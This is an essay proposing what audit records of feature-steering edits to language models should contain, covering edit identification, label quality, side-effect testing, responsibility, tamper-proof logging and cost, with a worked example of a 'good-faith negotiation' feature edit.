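An auditor with full access to a model still needs to know which edit to run and what result the developer claims. The entry "increased good-faith negotiation" gives neither, because it has no feature number, strength or measurement. Each of the six premises behind named edits can fail in its own way, so an adequate record needs fields that would expose each failure.

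### Which edit the developer made

Premise 1 requires that an engineer be able to repeat the edit from the record. Tatsat and Shater meet part of this requirement in their May 2026 paper on how AI agents decide to use tools, also called *Beyond the Black Box*. They specify each feature by its model, the source of its dictionary and its number. The number alone would not be enough, because in their list of features for Gemma 3 27B, number 10,969 refers to one feature in layer 40 and a different one in layer 53. They also warn that a feature's identity may drift with a different saved version of the model or a change in how the dictionary is trained.

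An audit record should include cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) of the model and dictionary files. It should also include the feature's direction, as a list of numbers, in case the dictionary becomes unavailable.

The record also needs the operation (adding, fixing or removing), its formula, its sign and its strength in stated units. A strength of 0.1 could mean 0.1 units along the direction, a tenth of the feature's highest value in training, or a tenth of the average length of the activations. Developers have used all three conventions. Leaving out these details can make two sound results look contradictory. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared because their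 methods differed.

The record also has to specify the tokens at which the edit changed the model's activations. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied agents that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when there is only one. They changed the activations only at the last token before the model's reply. Making the same change at every token would be a different edit.

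The record also has to specify which users the edit applied to and when it started and ended. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. Months afterwards, the bank must find out which model version and settings that customer received. Since a temporary edit may leave the version number unchanged, investigators would also need this information to tell whether the customer had talked to an edited model.

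For a permanent edit, the record should include fingerprints of the weights before and after. An auditor can then apply the stored direction to the old weights and compare the result with the new ones. The comparison has to allow for rounding, because even a tiny difference in one weight changes the fingerprint completely.

### What the label is worth

Premise 2 fails if the label is false, and an auditor can't judge whether it is false without knowing how it was produced. Tatsat and Shater's table of labelling steps is a good starting point. After a language model writes a label in the usual way, they check it against the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They use Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check, and they call the finished labels "interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

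*Beyond the Black Box* labels feature 106,054 in layer 23 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B "legal and formal language" in one table and "legal / formal policy language" in another. A search of a log for "policy" would find only the second. A record should therefore store the label's exact wording, who or what wrote it, and the passages it came from.

Tatsat and Shater's steps cover only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. The record should therefore also give error rates for input fit, completeness and output fit, measured on new passages, and list known counterexamples. For instance, the entry for the "references to coffee" feature would list coffins as a counterexample.

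Zavattari and colleagues trust labels even less, and offer theirs "as color rather than evidence". One group of features in Gemma 2 2B included some labelled "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined". These labels sound relevant to whether an agent asks a question, but changing the group's values turned none of 78 needless questions into actions. Changing another group, with labels such as "questions and inquiries", turned four of the 78 into actions, too few to rule out chance. A reviewer who saw only the labels could easily have approved an edit to the first group that would have done nothing.

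The record should have a separate field for premise 3, because a successful edit doesn't prove that the feature is a whole concept. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that changing behaviour by steering a feature shows that the feature has a causal effect, but not that it is indivisible or that the dictionary has divided the model's concepts correctly. The record should list other features that seem to hold part of the concept. If the developer claims to have removed something, the record should also give the results of a search for what remains, such as a linear probe run on the edited model.

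### What the edit did

Premise 4 fails when an edit has unrecorded side effects. To support a claim that an edit's effects are contained, the record should include control results for the unedited model, for several edit strengths, for edits of equal size in random directions, and for tests unrelated to the label. Lan and colleagues recommend similar checks for interpretability research in general, including tests on random samples of data and reports of negative results.

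The record should also describe the tests. When Zavattari and colleagues tested one model, their program didn't stop at the end of a reply and attached the next word to it, so "d1" became "d1user" and a correct action counted as an error. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and every edit look better by comparison. The researchers noticed the problem because the unedited model's results didn't match its earlier behaviour. After they fixed the program, the two agreed to within 8 percentage points in all 13 evaluations. A record should include this comparison, since a faulty baseline can make a useless edit look successful.

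One study didn't record how far each edit moved the activations. It reports that the random directions used as a control moved them only a little, so the control doesn't show what a random push as large as the feature edits would have done. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the length of every push.

The record should also give the number of prompts and random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), a range for each result, and how many features and strengths the developer tried before choosing this one. Without these details, it is easy to understate uncertainty. For example, Zavattari and colleagues used a simulated supervisor with limited attention to estimate how much oversight the agents needed. In one run, steering reduced that burden by 73%, but repeating the simulation with 1,000 other seeds gave reductions from 45% to 95%. An entry reading "oversight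 reduced by 73%" would be misleading about the edit, even though it is accurate for one seed.

### Who is responsible, and for what

Premise 6 ties the edit to a person, a purpose and a standard. Ojewale and colleagues propose storing approvals and waivers (permissions to skip a requirement) in the same log as the technical changes, along with their reasons and limits. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and emails. They also propose versioning prompts and safety policies, so that every change has an author and a time. They don't mention feature edits, but a temporary edit is also a setting applied to a fixed model and could go into the same log.

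The record should state the threshold for success before the tests begin. Besides steering, Zavattari and colleagues made permanent changes to models by training a small set of added weights, and they decided beforehand that each change had to cut the oversight burden by at least half. Three repetitions on Microsoft's Phi-4 gave cuts of 28%, 49.5% and 72%. A developer who could set the threshold afterwards might choose 49% and report two successes out of three instead of one. The researchers kept their thresholds and predictions in their own notes, and they acknowledge that readers have to trust their account of the order of events. A time stamp from an outside service would let readers verify that order.

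The record should also state the conditions for reversing the edit, such as "switch off if refusals of harmless requests exceed 10%", and name someone with the authority to switch it off. Otherwise, an edit approved for a two-week trial could run for years because nobody had the job of ending it.

### Keeping the record trustworthy

Even a complete record is of little use if the developer can rewrite it after a complaint, or if nobody can run the edit again. Either problem would defeat premise 5. US drug and medical-device companies have followed rules on the first problem since 1997, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11 on electronic records. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997).

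The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires companies to limit access to authorised people and to be able to produce complete copies for inspection. Their systems must automatically record when someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide what was there before. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) also requires companies to keep this audit trail for at least as long as the records it covers. Under such a rule, a developer who renamed the feature "sycophantic praise" to "courtesy" would have to leave the old name visible.

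Part 11 protects the history of a record, but even with a perfect copy of the log, an auditor can't test an edit on a model that no longer runs. Zavattari and colleagues stored a fingerprint of each run's configuration but didn't record the exact code version for most runs, so the code they released may differ from the code that produced a particular result. To make an edit repeatable, the developer has to keep the model, the direction, the code and the test prompts together for as long as it keeps the log.

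Nian and colleagues offer a shorter form, the Auditability Card, with six questions about a whole system:

1. Which actions does it record?
2. Which phases of its work does the record cover?
3. Which policies can someone check mechanically from the record?
4. What chain of responsibility does the record show?
5. What protects the record from changes?
6. What happens when logs are missing?

The paper fills in the card for Aegis, its own tool for intercepting agents' actions. Aegis does well on the first question because it records each action's name, inputs, output, time and policy decision. On the fourth, it identifies the immediate actor but only part of the chain behind it, and on the last, it has no built-in means of recovery. A regulator would learn a lot from a one-page card like this about whether a company's log of feature edits is complete, but none of the six questions covers whether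 an edit did what its name suggests.

### The completed record for "good-faith negotiation"

This edit comes from the prisoner's dilemma experiment in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025). The table sorts the information in the paper into the fields derived from the six premises. An asterisk marks a newly proposed field, one not specifically included in the Auditability Card, Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail, Part 11 or Tatsat and Shater's labelling table.

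| Field | What the paper gives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and fingerprint | "LLaMA3-8B" in the main text, the instruction-tuned version in the results table; no fingerprint | Partial |
| Dictionary, layer and feature number | Han's dictionary, revision 53425c3; feature 30,695; layer 25, which appears only in a web link | Supplied |
| Stored direction* | In the public dictionary, not in the paper | Partial |
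| Operation and formula* | Adds the feature to the residual stream | Supplied |
| Sign* | Adding it lowers defection in the main text and raises it in the appendix | Contradictory |
| Strength and units* | Chosen separately for each model; no value given for Llama | Missing |
| Tokens and users affected* | Tokens not specified; no users | Missing |
| Start and end times | None, since nobody deployed the edit | Not applicable |
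| Exact label | "good-faith negotiation" in the abstract, "good/bad faith negotiation" in the appendix | Contradictory |
| Label's author and evidence | Strongest activations and a histogram; no author named | Partial |
| Label's error rates* | None | Missing |
| Known counterexamples* | Mentions religious as well as business uses | Partial |
| Other features that hold the concept* | None | Missing |
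| Unedited baseline* | 70% defection | Supplied |
| Intended effect | 47% or 75% defection with the feature added | Contradictory |
| Side-effect tests | "Green" and "blue" still add up to nearly 100% | Partial |
| Random-direction control* | None, but a histogram shows the effects of other features | Partial |
| Uncertainty* | A curve for each of the 64 histories; no ranges for the averages | Partial |
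| Features and strengths tried | 2,339 features for Gemma-2B; no count for Llama | Partial |
| Purpose | More cooperative agents | Supplied |
| Author and approver | Chojnacki; no approver | Partial |
| Standard set in advance | None | Missing |
| Conditions for reversal* | None | Missing |
| Protection and retention | Published paper and code; no stated retention period | Partial |
| Means to run the edit again* | Public model, dictionary and code | Supplied |

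A research paper doesn't need an approver or an end date, but other gaps would matter to any reader. The histogram of other features, for example, partly makes up for the lack of random directions because it puts the 28-point difference in context. Chojnacki found several features that moved defection by more than 60 points, so the good-faith feature is far from the strongest, and a sceptic could reasonably ask how many features with unrelated names have at least as large an effect as the good-faith feature.

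The one-line record, "increased good-faith negotiation", fills only two of the 25 fields, the sign ("increased") and the label ("good-faith negotiation"). The paper contradicts itself on both, but a compliance officer who read only this record would not know that the evidence is least clear on these two points.

Nian and colleagues' measure of record fidelity gives a rough comparison. For a single action it is

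fidelity = required fields recovered / required fields

To repeat this edit, an engineer needs to know the model, feature, operation, sign, strength and tokens. The paper specifies the first three, so its fidelity is 3/6. The one-line record specifies only the sign, so its fidelity is 1/6. The published code might supply the strength and tokens, which would raise the paper's score to 5/6, but the engineer would still have to guess the sign, and a wrong guess would reverse the edit.

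A log can still have short entries if each one links to a full record. A better entry would be: "Added feature 30,695 (good and bad faith). Defection in one game: 70% before, 47% or 75% after (sources conflict). No tests outside the game." This takes a few seconds longer to read, but a reviewer can see from it that the evidence is too weak to approve the edit.

### Cost

Detailed records take time and money, and regulators may stop enforcing some requirements if companies find them too expensive, as happened with Part 11. In guidance on the rule, the FDA reported concerns that some interpretations would greatly increase costs and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. The main complaints included audit trails and record retention. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the agency decided in 2003 not to enforce several of these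 requirements for the time being, although companies still had to follow the underlying manufacturing rules.

Most fields in the record of a feature edit take very little storage or time. A direction in Llama 3 8B is 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. The model and dictionary are much larger, but a developer needs to store each version only once, however many edits use it. Checking a label and signing an entry are quick.

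Testing takes more work. With 1,000 prompts, a developer who tests the unedited model, three strengths of the edit and 20 random directions has to generate and score 24,000 replies. That is reasonable for an edit that will affect a million customers, but too much for one that an engineer is trying out for an afternoon. Repeating the tests for every customer is also impractical if a product adjusts features separately for each one.

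### Trade secrets and privacy

A company that considers its dictionary valuable may object to giving outsiders a feature's direction. It can instead put a fingerprint of the direction in the record and show the direction itself only to an auditor. The auditor recomputes the fingerprint, and a match proves that the direction is the one the company originally recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest such hashed summaries, along with encryption and redaction, to answer the complaint that audits are too invasive. However, a fingerprint is useful only if an auditor eventually sees the direction. If a public log contains only a fingerprint for the feature, readers can confirm that an edit exists but not what it does.

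Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with laws that limit how much personal data an organisation keeps, and they don't establish which safeguards would resolve the conflict. For a feature edit, the record can usually contain the rule that selected the users, such as "all customers in Germany", instead of their names. A customer who complains can supply the date and place of the conversation, and the company can then work out whether the edit applied. If the company chose users at random, however, it would have to keep the assignments.

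### Box-ticking

A developer can also fill in every field without learning anything about the edit. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to set minimum requirements rather than serve as a definitive test of quality. Lin and Liu propose that researchers who make causal claims state the assumptions behind them. They accept that these statements could also become boilerplate, but say reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones.

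Their evidence suggests that voluntary disclosure is limited. One coder read ten interpretability papers and found no section on these assumptions in any of them. Six papers discussed some of the assumptions, and four, including Bricken et al. and Templeton et al., stated none. A larger check of 30 papers also found no such sections, but it covered only titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one.

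Lin and Liu's best safeguard is to ask that each core assumption come with a test, an analysis of what would change if it were false, or a statement of what finding would count against it. An audit record can include one of these for each claim. For example, "exam accuracy fell by less than 2 points on 1,000 questions" is more useful than boilerplate such as "no significant side effects" because someone could refute it by repeating the test.

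Someone then has to check the recorded results. Before submitting their paper, Zavattari and colleagues had an outside AI model try to refute it. In response to its six findings, they chose their settings using only training data, added ranges to their results and ran more controls. An auditor could do the same kind of check on a sample of log entries. If 10 of the 100 entries in a log have false results, repeating the tests for 20 chosen at random will catch at least one about 90% of the time. Developers who know their entries will be sampled have a good reason to run the tests properly.

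### Matching the detail to the stakes

These objections are reasons to require less detail for minor edits, but some fields should never be optional. Nian and colleagues point out that nobody can recover a field that was never recorded if it left no trace elsewhere, and that signing a record later doesn't prove that nobody altered it before then. But an auditor can produce test results years later if the edit can still be repeated. A sensible rule is to record, for every edit, whatever is easy to record and impossible to recover later, and to require the more laborious measurements as the possible harm increases. The three levels in this table are a proposal based on this rule.

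| Stakes | Example | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An engineer's trial with no customers | Fields that identify the edit, exact label, purpose, author |
| Medium | Less flattery in a support chatbot | Low-stakes fields, label tests, baseline, intended and side effects at several strengths, approver, standard, conditions for reversal |
| High | Recruitment, lending, or refusal of dangerous requests | All fields, with results repeated by an outside party |

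The feature's label shouldn't determine the level, since editing a feature labeled "politeness" may also affect refusals. A developer could set the initial level based on how the system is used, then raise it if the first tests reveal an unexpected effect. Any claim that a developer has removed something dangerous should count as high-stakes, because people may drop other precautions if they believe it.

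Products that adjust features all the time need a different arrangement, and US medical device law offers a possible model. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again for each one. A company could similarly test a feature at strengths from 0 to 2, get approval for that range, and afterwards log only the strength and time of each adjustment. It would have to test many points within the range, since a slightly stronger edit can backfire, as the refusal edit in *CorrSteer* did.

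### How far record-keeping secures premises 1 and 6

Any developer can meet premise 1. It requires storing a few kilobytes of data per edit and a copy of the model, and taking care to record units and signs. The good-faith edit fails it only because it lacks details that Chojnacki could have added in a sentence. The premise doesn't depend on the feature's name, since an engineer can repeat the edit just as easily without one.

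Premise 6 is only partly a matter of record-keeping. A company can always record who made a feature edit, who approved it and what it was for. It can also record a standard, but no current rule sets one for feature edits, so most companies would have to write their own. An auditor could then check whether a company followed its standard, but not whether the standard was strict enough.

Even that finding depends on measurements. Suppose a company had approved the good-faith edit on the condition that defection fell below 50%. The edit would have met that condition according to the figure in the main text, but not according to the one in the appendix. The auditor would know who approved the edit and why, but would have to run the model to find out whether it met the condition.
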